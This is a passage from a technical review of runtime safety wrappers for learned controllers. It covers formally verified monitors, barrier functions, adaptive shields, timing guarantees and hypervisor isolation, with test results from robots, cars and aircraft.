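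The proof predicts no crashes with the wrappers, so their absence mainly shows that the implementation and the simulator matched the model. The researchers had to change the simulator to get this match. In its original configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed, so a car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 in response to "brake". The researchers switched to direct control of acceleration and trained new networks. They also found a few crashes in which the car braked as the proof requires and still hit the car in front. These disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in smaller time steps.

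#### A proof that did not fit the vehicle

*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, gives a second proof in the same logic, for an off-road vehicle called the Polaris MRZR. A neural network is meant to steer the vehicle through a series of waypoints, each with a required heading. The vehicle is "safe" if it can still reach the next waypoint within a set error. Because it has a minimum turning radius, it can't do so if it gets too close at the wrong angle.

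The authors describe the vehicle by the two points around which it would circle if it steered as sharply as possible to the left or right. The state is safe if the vehicle faces within 90 degrees of the required heading and neither point lies in a forbidden zone near the waypoint. They proved two theorems:

1. If the vehicle is in a safe state and takes a safe action, it remains in a safe state.
2. In every safe state, the vehicle has either reached the waypoint or has a steering command that is safe for some positive length of time.

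The second theorem resembles deadlock freedom because it ensures that the wrapper never runs out of permitted commands. However, the model assumes that the controller can change its command at any instant, so the theorem sets no minimum time between changes and doesn't establish how often a real computer would have to check. Staying in the safe region also doesn't ensure that a vehicle reaches its destination, since a parked vehicle stays there too.

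The model also treats the vehicle as a single point that steers instantly on flat ground. In a simulation close to this model, an early network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the wrapper worked. The real MRZR responded more sluggishly and less accurately. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network on a more realistic simulation, and it then drove the vehicle well, but they could not use the wrapper with it because the proof's model no longer matched the vehicle's motion. The proof had taken several person-months and was, to their knowledge, the largest safety proof in KeYmaera X. They doubted that the same manual approach could handle friction, uneven ground and steering delays.

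### Computing reachable states during operation

At run time, a wrapper can calculate where the next command might lead instead of relying on a formula proved in advance. It starts with a small set containing every state the machine could be in, given the accuracy of its sensors. It then uses the equations of motion to project this set forward in short time steps and checks the result against the switching rule. Zheng and colleagues identify this method as a concrete basis for Simplex switching.

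The calculation considers only the current situation, so it can permit commands that a general formula would reject. But computers can't represent most sets of states exactly, so at each step they replace the true set with a slightly larger, simpler shape, such as a box. The excess accumulates, and after many steps the calculated set may overlap an obstacle that the machine could never hit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that more precise calculations take longer, and that on a small onboard computer it is hard to guarantee they finish before the next command is due. A wrapper can treat an unfinished check as a rejection, but it will then intervene often.

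Maderbacher and colleagues' tool does most of its computation before the machine runs. It computes an initial recoverable region by starting from a small set of states and following the fallback controller until no new states appear. If the advanced controller proposes a command during operation that leads outside this region, the tool tries to prove that the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from there too. If it succeeds, it permanently adds the new states to the region.

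Their specifications can include deadlines (bounded liveness). They tested the design on a simulated racing car that must never leave the track and must get off the curbs at its edge within 2 time units of driving onto them. The tool translates this deadline into an automaton with a clock, like the observer used for UPPAAL, and makes the clock part of the machine's state. A car that has been on the curb for 0.5 units may therefore be recoverable, while one with the same position and speed that has been there for 1.9 units isn't. The wrapper switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still meet the deadline.

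On a desktop computer, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, checking a command about 10 milliseconds, and extending the region less than a second. The car needed many extensions on its first lap and about 40 on each later lap, because it never returned to exactly the same position. A moving machine often could not wait for an extension to finish, so Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the wrapper could switch to the fallback controller at once and run the proof in the background.

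The car model lets speed change instantly, so the fallback controller can stop the simulated car in no distance, and the recoverable region contains no allowance for braking. The tests show that a wrapper can enforce a deadline this way, but engineers would have to add acceleration to the model before relying on the region for a real car.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h* gives every state a number that is positive inside a chosen safe region and zero at its edge. The wrapper permits a command only if *h* does not fall too quickly, for example if

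d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly *h* may fall, so it can approach zero but never pass it. As *ShieldNN* (2020) explains, this turns a requirement about the whole future into a test of the current command.

For the robot approaching an obstacle, a natural choice is the distance left over after braking, *h* = *x* − *v*²/2*b*. Its rate of change under an acceleration *a* is −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*), so the condition becomes

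*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

With γ = 5 per second, *b* = 2 m/s² and a speed of 0.2 m/s, a robot 5 centimetres from the obstacle has an *h* of 4 centimetres and a limit on *a* of 0, so it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 1 m/s² or more at 3 centimetres, and at the full 2 m/s² at 1 centimetre. The wrapper slows the robot gradually, whereas a Simplex wrapper would not intervene at first and would then brake hard. Wrappers that act gradually usually project the AI's command onto the permitted set.

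The mathematical guarantee assumes that the wrapper checks continuously, but a real wrapper checks at intervals, and *h* can become negative in between. *BarrierNet* (2021), which builds the condition into the last layer of a neural network, ignores this effect and acknowledges that the safety measure in its experiments might dip slightly below the limit. The 2022 barrier-certificate design avoids the gap by estimating the barrier's value over the whole period until the next check. It subtracts a bound on the error and switches to the fallback controller if the result is not positive. Delays in the machine itself require another extension, so *Control Barrier Functionals* (2022) replaces the function of the current state with one that depends on the machine's recent history.

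Jäger and colleagues list other difficulties. Finding a valid barrier function for a machine with complicated dynamics and limited actuators is still an open problem. Close to the edge, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the actuators jerk and wear out. If constraints conflict, the optimisation may have no solution.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Work before operation | Work at each check | Main difficulty |
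|---|---|---|---|
| Differential dynamic logic | Proof guided by experts | Evaluate a formula | Proofs for realistic models take great effort |
| Reachable sets during operation | Verify a fallback controller and its region | Compute where the command may lead | The computation may be too slow or too cautious |
| Barrier functions | Find a suitable function | Usually a small optimisation problem | Suitable functions are hard to find, and the basic condition ignores time between checks |

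These methods can also be combined. Jäger and colleagues compute recoverable regions in advance for many separate conditions, such as different path curvatures. While the robot drives, their wrapper assembles the region for the robot's current situation and chooses among several fallback controllers. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. This is probably the most practical design for a small robot with a limited computer, because the slow calculations are finished before the robot moves.

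### When one deadline is too strict

The formula for stopping distance can also be solved for the delay. A robot with *d* metres of free space can afford a total delay of

τ = *d*/*v* − *v*/2*b*.

If the robot has 5 centimetres in which to stop and brakes at 2 m/s², the wrapper must take over within 0.475 seconds at 0.1 m/s, 0.2 seconds at 0.2 m/s and 0.025 seconds at 0.4 m/s. A single deadline for all three speeds would have to be 0.025 seconds. That is 19 times stricter than necessary at 0.1 m/s, so engineers might reject a design that is safe in practice.

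Wilson and colleagues illustrated the problem with a racing car in an earlier paper, *Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS* (2024). The car's controller must respond within 8 milliseconds in curves but has 10 milliseconds on straights, so a single deadline would have to be 8 milliseconds everywhere. They propose giving the computer's scheduler two modes instead. In the faster mode, the scheduler could postpone other tasks or raise the processor's clock speed.

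The 8 and 10 millisecond figures are illustrative, but the paper also reports a simulation of a car on a track. The controller's response could take up to 130 milliseconds because of other tasks, and at high speed the car crashed. A response time of 91 milliseconds was fast enough to avoid a crash on that track. The researchers then reduced the response time to 91 milliseconds only when the car strayed too far from the centre line, and the car completed the track. On average, it needed the faster response for 1.5 seconds out of every 100. These results come from simulated runs, and the researchers leave rigorous proofs to future work.

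*Soteria* reports a similar result for whole environments. The same car with the same worst-case delay was safe on one track and unsafe on another. In a simpler simulation, a car followed another that sometimes braked hard. Checking once per second was enough when the leading car stayed below 30 miles per hour, but the follower needed two checks per second at 40 and five at 50. These rates come from statistical sampling, so rare crashes are still possible.

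When deadlines vary with the situation, the mode change itself has a deadline, because the scheduler must finish it before the car needs the faster response. If the change takes 50 milliseconds and the car is driving at 10 metres per second, the scheduler must start at least half a metre before the curve. Wilson and colleagues therefore use a monitoring task that predicts the car's path and requests the change in advance.

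## Does the proof still hold for the code and the computer that run it?

The proofs so far are about models, but a robot runs machine code, usually on a processor shared with other programs. Turning a model into running code takes several steps, and an error in any of them can invalidate the guarantee.

| Step | What can break |
|---|---|
| Model to source code | The programmer omits or changes a case |
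| Real numbers to machine numbers | Rounding or overflow makes an unsafe command look safe |
| Source code to machine code | The compiler produces code that does something else |
| Scheduling | Another task occupies the processor when the wrapper needs it |
| Operating system | A driver returns an old reading, or another program overwrites the wrapper's memory |
| Network | A message arrives late or not at all |

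The first step can go wrong even in a tiny program. In Benjumea and colleagues' Dafny model of the Safe-ROS interceptor, a velocity command has three whole numbers. The ROS message that the Python program handles has six decimal numbers, three for linear motion and three for rotation. If a programmer set only the first three to zero, the program would appear to match the model, but a turning robot would keep turning. Nothing suggests that the Safe-ROS code has this fault, but a proof about the model can't rule it out.

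### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Engineers can avoid writing the check by hand. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for turning a proof in differential dynamic logic into a runtime monitor. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, apply it to a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle. The robot is at distance *d* from the obstacle, its top speed is *V*, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. In the model, the controller has two options:

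1. If *d* ≥ ε*V*, choose any speed *v* between 0 and *V*.
2. Stop, at any distance.

The first option is safe because the robot can't travel further than ε*V* before the next decision, even at top speed.

A real controller then proposes some speed *v*⁺, and the monitor has to determine whether the model's controller could have made the same choice. In the logic, this is the formula

⟨controller⟩ (*v* = *v*⁺),

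which is true if some run of the controller ends with *v* equal to *v*⁺. ModelPlex rewrites the formula one program statement at a time. A choice between two options becomes "or", a test becomes "and", and "choose any *v*" becomes "there is a *v* such that". In the end only arithmetic remains:

(*d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*) or *v*⁺ = 0.

The full formula also checks the constants and the clock. ModelPlex proves that the model permits any command satisfying the final formula, so the safety proof covers every command that passes the monitor.

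With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and an ε of 0.22 seconds, the robot may drive only if it is at least 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle. At a distance of 5 centimetres, the monitor rejects even a request for 5 centimetres per second, which would move the robot 1.1 centimetres before the next decision. This is because the monitor's test comes from the model, which uses the top speed instead of the requested one.

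A second formula checks whether the physical world still fits the model:

0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺).

Here *t*⁺ is the time since the last decision and *d*⁺ is the new distance reading. Comparing *d*⁺ with the exact predicted distance would cause constant false alarms because sensors are imprecise, so ModelPlex uses the looser condition that the safety proof relied on. If the robot drives at 25 centimetres per second, a reading after 0.2 seconds must be at least 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 centimetres. A reading after 0.23 seconds fails at any distance, because the model assumes a decision at least every 0.22 seconds.

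If a command fails the first check, the wrapper stops the robot and the proof still holds. If the second check fails, one of the proof's assumptions is false, so no response comes with a guarantee. The program then raises an alarm and leaves recovery to whatever code the engineers have supplied.

### From the monitor to machine code

VeriPhy, the tool that Bohrer and colleagues built on ModelPlex, automates the remaining steps to an executable program. It replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers and rounds outwards, so that the interval always contains the true value. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. Suppose the monitor requires a distance of at least 55,000 micrometres and the calculated distance lies between 54,900 and 55,100. The result is "unknown", and the wrapper stops the robot as it would after a failed check. Rounding can therefore cause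 an unnecessary stop but can't let an unsafe command through.

VeriPhy writes the wrapper in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that the machine code does what the source code specifies. Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the CakeML program implements the monitor. The chain of proofs thus runs from the robot's equation of motion to code for ordinary ARM or x64 processors. A separate, verified program rechecks the original safety proof. The proofs in the paper have around 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the corridor robot took 6.5 seconds.

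The proof still assumes that some parts work correctly, including the drivers for the sensors and motors, the solver that handles arithmetic during the proof, and the mechanism that keeps the untrusted controller out of the wrapper's memory. The guarantee also no longer holds if the program runs out of memory.

In the published program, the wrapper calls the untrusted controller and continues only when the call returns. If an engineer wrote this call to wait for a neural network to finish, a frozen network would freeze the wrapper too, and neither check would run. The call should instead return immediately with the latest available command.

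Bohrer and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small robot with a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to top speed near an obstacle. The wrapper intervened about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. A control cycle on the robot took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mainly because the distance sensor's driver was written in Python. The researchers used the top of that range, 220 milliseconds, as ε in their simulations, but they had no proof that a cycle could never take longer.

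### Proofs with no room for error

VeriPhy's intervals protect the wrapper's calculations but don't help if the motors carry out a command inexactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that some models with valid safety proofs can't tolerate any such error.

Their simplest example is a robot at distance *p* from a wall that can only stand still or move towards it. Every *T* seconds, it may choose any speed *v* ≥ 0 for which *p* − *Tv* ≥ 0. This is provably safe in exact arithmetic. In practice, a command of 0 might produce a tiny positive speed, and after enough cycles the robot would touch the wall. Braking earlier only delays this. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct the error by choosing a *v* for which

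*p* − *T*(*v* + δ) ≥ 0,

where δ is the largest possible error in speed. With *T* = 1 and δ = 0.25, a robot right at the wall would have to choose −0.25 or less.

Teuber and colleagues define robustness as a game between two players. Demon picks a command that the model permits, and Angel picks the environment's behaviour and errors up to a given bound. The model is robust if Demon can always keep the machine safe. When the error bound is zero, this only requires that the controller always has a safe command available. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, VeriPhy's developers also used games in follow-up work to make verified execution more robust and cover more kinds of model.

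A cruise-control model that earlier researchers had proved safe was not robust. The model assumed that the car would brake at exactly its maximum rate, so a car that braked slightly less hard could crash. Teuber and colleagues repaired the model and proved the new version robust. The highway-car proof described earlier avoids this weakness if engineers set its guaranteed braking rate below what the brakes can achieve.

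Researchers next verified neural networks against such models, with the errors included. They then generated code that uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with a binary point in a set position. A tool chose the number of bits for each variable so that the total rounding error stayed within the proved bound.

| Controller | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Code generation | Running time in processor cycles |
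|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

Including the errors made verification slower but still practical for networks of this size. The two cruise-control networks have 256 neurons each and the aircraft networks 270. In three of the four cases, the network chooses among a few fixed actions, and a tiny error can change its choice when two actions score almost equally. The proof must then show that the machine stays safe after the choice changes.

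Choosing the number of bits separately for each variable saved only 2% to 6% of the bits and almost no time. The savings were much larger for a simple formula that controls the robot near the wall. Its 32-bit version was far more accurate than the proof required, so the tool could reduce it to at most 17 bits, which cut the running time from 68 cycles to 30.

The cycle counts are for an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can configure for one task. They come from the tool that designs the circuit, not from timing a physical chip. At an assumed clock rate of 100 megahertz, 567 cycles take 5.67 microseconds. Ordinary processors are much less predictable, as the pendulum experiment below shows.

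### Generating code from a timed model

VeriPhy starts from a physical model, so engineers who have verified a wrapper's deadlines in UPPAAL, which uses timed automata, need a different translation. An invariant in a timed automaton can stop time until the wrapper acts, which no program can do. The automaton may also allow an action at any moment between, for example, one and two seconds, so the program has to choose a specific time.

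*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) presents a tool that translates UPPAAL models into Go programs. The tool first converts the model into an intermediate form that makes the passage of time explicit and removes ambiguities. It also adds monitors that check the timing invariants while the generated program runs. These monitors are useful when the verified component works with older, unverified software. In a case study of an industrial control system, they detected timing violations caused by such software, and the program mitigated them.

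This kind of monitor detects a late response only after it is late. The machine is still safe if the fallback controller has enough time left to act, so engineers should set the monitor's limit well below the physical deadline. Go does little to prevent delays, because its automatic memory management and its own task scheduler have no guaranteed maximum delay.

### What one unit of time stands for

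A model checker measures time in abstract units, not seconds. The two-unit deadline proved for the strawberry robot therefore applies to the real machine only once engineers have chosen how long a unit lasts and shown that the real software always responds within two units.

To show this, they need upper limits on three quantities:

- the wrapper's worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take on that computer without interruption
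- the time for which other tasks can hold it up
- the delay of every message between the sensor and the motors.

Measurements alone can't supply these limits, because the slowest case may not have occurred during the test.

For the second quantity, engineers can use a standard formula if the tasks have fixed priorities and run at regular intervals. On one processor core, the wrapper's worst response time *R* is the smallest solution of

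*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ.

*C* is the wrapper's worst-case execution time. The sum covers all higher-priority tasks, each of which needs up to *C*ⱼ of processor time every *T*ⱼ. The term in brackets is rounded up and gives the number of times each task can interrupt the wrapper.

Suppose the wrapper needs 2 milliseconds and a LiDAR (laser scanner) driver with higher priority needs 3 milliseconds out of every 10. Then *R* = 2 + 3 = 5 milliseconds. If a neural network also has higher priority and needs 30 milliseconds out of every 50, the LiDAR driver can interrupt five times before the wrapper finishes, so *R* = 2 + 5 × 3 + 30 = 47 milliseconds. If the network could take 36 milliseconds instead of 30, the two higher-priority tasks could need 3/10 + 36/50 = 102% of the processor's time, and there would be no limit on how long the wrapper might wait.

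Giving the wrapper a higher priority than the network brings the calculated *R* back to 5 milliseconds. But priority controls only which task gets the processor. The two programs may still share memory and caches (small, fast stores for recently used data), even when they run on different cores. A neural network that reads large amounts of data can push the wrapper's data out of a shared cache and occupy the connection to main memory. This increases the wrapper's execution time *C*, so a value measured while the network was idle is too low.

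*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software and chips used for neural networks are designed for good average speed rather than a predictable worst case. A graphics processor, for example, greatly reduces the average response time but makes individual response times highly variable. The problem gets worse when several networks share one processor.

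Message delays can be unlimited too, since a wireless network may lose a message. A common remedy is a timer in the motor controller that stops the machine if no command arrives for a set time. Engineers can then include the timer's setting in the delay budget.

### Two domains on one chip

Nesti and colleagues, most of whom work at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, developed a design that reduces this interference without a second computer. They first described it in a September 2025 preprint. It uses a hypervisor called CLARE, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into separate virtual machines. The "rich domain" runs the neural network on Linux. The "safe domain" runs the monitor and the fallback controller, and it alone can command the motors. Each domain has its own processor cores and memory. CLARE can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth for each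 domain. Three of the researchers have a financial stake in the company that sells CLARE.

#### A pendulum with a four-millisecond deadline

The first test was to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a new motor command every 4 milliseconds. The safe domain had one core and ran a real-time operating system, which schedules tasks to meet deadlines. The rich domain had three cores.

The monitor calculates an instability index,

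*x*ᵀ*Px*,

from the two angles and their rates of change, which make up the vector *x*. The matrix *P* defines an ellipsoid that the researchers estimated to lie inside the recoverable region. The index is 0 when the pendulum stands still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When the index reaches 1, the monitor hands control to the fallback controller. It returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In one trial, somebody pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback controller took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

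The researchers measured how long each operation took in 10,000 samples.

| Operation | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the angle sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Calculate the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Decide which controller acts | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Send the pendulum's state to the network | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Complete round trip through the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

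The first five operations, all in the safe domain, took less than 13 microseconds in total, even adding up their longest times. The round trip through the network varied by a factor of almost 14, and the slowest finished 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond deadline. The network has only 769 parameters and does the same arithmetic every time, so most of the variation probably comes from Linux and the software around it.

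The design doesn't depend on the network meeting this deadline, because the monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a new command and can switch to the fallback controller if it hasn't. The main benefit of the separation is that engineers need guaranteed time limits only for the short tasks in the safe domain. The measurements don't provide such guarantees, though. At one sample every 4 milliseconds, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation.

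The switching rule also has a gap, because the monitor checks only the pendulum's current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because time and computing resources were limited and because their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region. They saw no failures in their tests. Their timings suggest that the safe domain probably had time for a simple prediction.

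#### A rover in a corridor

The second test used a Scout Mini, the same type of robot as in Safe-ROS. The safe domain controlled the LiDAR and the motors. It reduced each scan to three distances (ahead and 45 degrees to either side) and sent them to a neural network in the rich domain, which also had a camera and an internet connection. The wrapper used three zones around the robot. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the robot until a human operator confirmed that it could continue.

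When the researchers commanded the robot to drive towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, the zones slowed it and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the wrapper triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle (100 milliseconds). They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The wrapper reduced the speed several times, and the robot completed the course without an emergency stop.

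The simulated attack shows that the speed limits work, but it provides little evidence about the isolation between the domains. The researchers changed the network's output through a channel they had built for this purpose, and nobody tried to break out of the rich domain.

Sending a 64-byte message to the other domain and back took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of 10,000 trials. The safe domain's full cycle, including the wait for the network, stayed within 100 milliseconds in 3,000 trials, or about five minutes of driving. But both domains ran Ubuntu, an ordinary version of Linux, so the safe domain had no real-time operating system to support a guarantee. The safe domain also contained far more unverified software than the pendulum's did, including all of ROS 2, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly, according to Nesti and colleagues. The pendulum's design is the better starting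 point for a robot that needs a proved deadline.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles for AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They state that the document is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. It still indicates what they are likely to look for.

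The regulators write that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so confidence in the system may have to come from its architecture. They are most concerned about AI that acts with little human oversight where a failure could seriously affect safety, because people may not be able to check its output in time. In such cases, either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to limit the effects of its failures.

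Several of their suggestions fit a safety wrapper closely. They recommend pairing AI with the simplest possible technology to keep unknown failures from causing harm, and using conventional systems to limit the AI's outputs. They also expect established nuclear principles to still apply: diversity (using different designs so that one fault doesn't affect them all), redundancy, separation and segregation. Safety should never depend on a single layer of protection, however robust. That includes a verified wrapper, so a nuclear robot should probably have another safeguard, such as a hardware cut-off.

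Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK regulator, takes a similar approach. It recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component, and lists automated supervision among the measures against AI failures. It mostly assumes the AI stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change is safe is usually infeasible. A wrapper could ease this problem for the limits it enforces, since its proof doesn't depend on how the AI behaves.

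Neither of the two Scout Mini systems fully meets the principle of separation.

| | Safe-ROS prototype | Sant'Anna rover |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Shared | One chip, divided by a hypervisor |
| LiDAR | Both subsystems use the same processed scans | Safe domain processes the scans and passes on three distances |
| Software diversity | Java for the safety agent, Python and C++ for navigation | Ubuntu and ROS 2 in both domains |
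| If the safety program crashes | The interceptor continues to forward commands | No new commands reach the motors |

Benjumea and colleagues note that the shared hardware in Safe-ROS is a limitation of the prototype, and that its operating system has no safety certification. The Sant'Anna rover separates its programs much better, but a failure of the chip, the power supply or the LiDAR would still affect both domains.

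The last row of the table matters most in practice. The Safe-ROS interceptor lets the robot drive unless it receives a stop request. If the agent crashes or loses its connection to the interceptor, the robot continues without protection. The same happens if the program that prepares the LiDAR scans stops, because the agent then no longer receives distances. Developers could fix this without new hardware by having the agent send a "safe to drive" message after each new scan. The interceptor would stop the robot whenever that message did not arrive in time.

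## What do tests show about the safety and performance of wrapped controllers?

Experiments can provide evidence about how often a wrapper will intervene, how much it will reduce performance, and whether the real machine matches the model. A proof about the wrapper covers any controller inside it but doesn't answer these questions. The most useful experiments run the same learned controller with and without its wrapper, as in the highway-car tests, where the wrapper prevented every crash and reduced performance only slightly in normal traffic.

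### Shields that adapt to their surroundings

A wrapper that must assume the worst conditions everywhere can be very restrictive. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let a wrapper (often called a "shield") relax its limits as it measures its surroundings. Their safety proof uses symbols for the unknown quantities, so it holds for whatever bounds the wrapper later establishes.

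One example is a train that must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 1 m/s² on level track, and the steepest possible descent would reduce this braking by 0.5 m/s². (These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores reaction time.) A fixed shield has to allow for the steepest descent all the way, so it must start braking 20² / (2 × 0.5) = 400 metres before the stopping point.

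An adaptive shield might determine from measurements that the slope at the train's position reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s². If this effect can grow by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre of track, it can't exceed 0.1 + 400 × 0.0005 = 0.3 m/s² over the next 400 metres. The train can then brake at 0.7 m/s² or more, so from 20 m/s it can stop within 20² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 286 metres. The shield can therefore let it continue for another 400 − 286 = 114 metres before braking.

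Measurements are noisy, so a bound can be wrong. Engineers therefore set a safety budget ε, and each new estimate uses up some of it. The theorem guarantees that a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The learned controller may choose which measurements to average, but it must choose them before seeing their values. Otherwise, it could pick the ones that make the track look flat.

Feng and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) in four simulated tasks, one of which had two settings. The table shows the average return (total reward per attempt) and the number of crashes for the unshielded controllers. The crash counts are averages over repeated training runs.

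| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing a hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
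| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes, in training or in the 10,000 test steps. The adaptive shield also recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost. The difference was greatest at the bridge, which the fixed shield never let the robot cross because it could not use what the robot saw. In training, shielding added at most 15% to the running time.

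As in the highway-car tests, the simulators matched the proof's assumptions, so the new information in these results is how much each shield reduced performance.

### From the equations to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their wrapper, which chooses among several fallback controllers, on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. In most tests the untrusted controller was an ordinary path follower, and the researchers created faults by reversing its steering.

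The first tests were 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as the proof, each with a three-second fault. Before accepting a command, the wrapper predicted where the robot would be one control period (0.05 seconds) later. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. The proof assumes continuous control, but the simulation held each command for 0.05 seconds, so the runs checked one of the proof's simplifications.

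The researchers then ran tests in Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator, with added wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on the physical robot. The table shows the results on circular paths for different prediction times.

| Prediction time | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation, physical robot | Interventions, physical robot | Violations, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
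| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The rule that had worked in 4,000 idealised runs failed in more than half of the interventions on the real robot. The proof's model leaves out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits, so the robot needed more room to recover than the wrapper calculated. Predicting further ahead compensated for this, but the researchers chose the prediction time by trial and error, and no proof supports it. We estimate from the number and average length of the interventions that the fallback controllers drove the robot for more than a third of the time. This share would be much lower in normal operation, because the researchers injected faults frequently.

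Jäger and colleagues also wrapped a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The wrapper intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting false triggers at the start and end of the track. They report no runs without the wrapper, so we can't tell whether the network would have broken the limit on its own.

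### Learned taxiing and collision avoidance

Boeing developed an experimental system in which a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the system failed. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. Retraining the network on these cases removed several failures, but it can't show that no others exist.

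Collins Aerospace, an aviation manufacturer, built a wrapper for this kind of network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional monitors that estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. One uses GPS, one looks for the line in the camera image, and one adds up measured accelerations. The wrapper uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence at the time and issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

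To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The wrapper intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, so this demonstration doesn't establish how reliably the design works.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a similar wrapper for avoiding other aircraft, again demonstrated with an intentionally defective network. In separate work, he and his colleagues used a verification tool on a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that the network sometimes failed to turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance.

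*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) doesn't require a verified fallback controller either. Its wrapper checks commands from both the learned controller and the fallback while the system runs. In simulated groups of F-16 fighter jets, the wrapper prevented collisions even though the neural controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

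### When to take over

A cautious switching rule hands control to the fallback controller early, sometimes when the AI would have been fine. A permissive rule keeps the AI in control until the last moment from which the fallback controller can recover, which leaves little margin for errors in the model. Tests by Jäger and colleagues show this trade-off. With a prediction time of 0.75 seconds, the robot used only 0.68 metres of the 1 metre it was allowed. With 0.5 seconds, it used the full metre and sometimes exceeded it.

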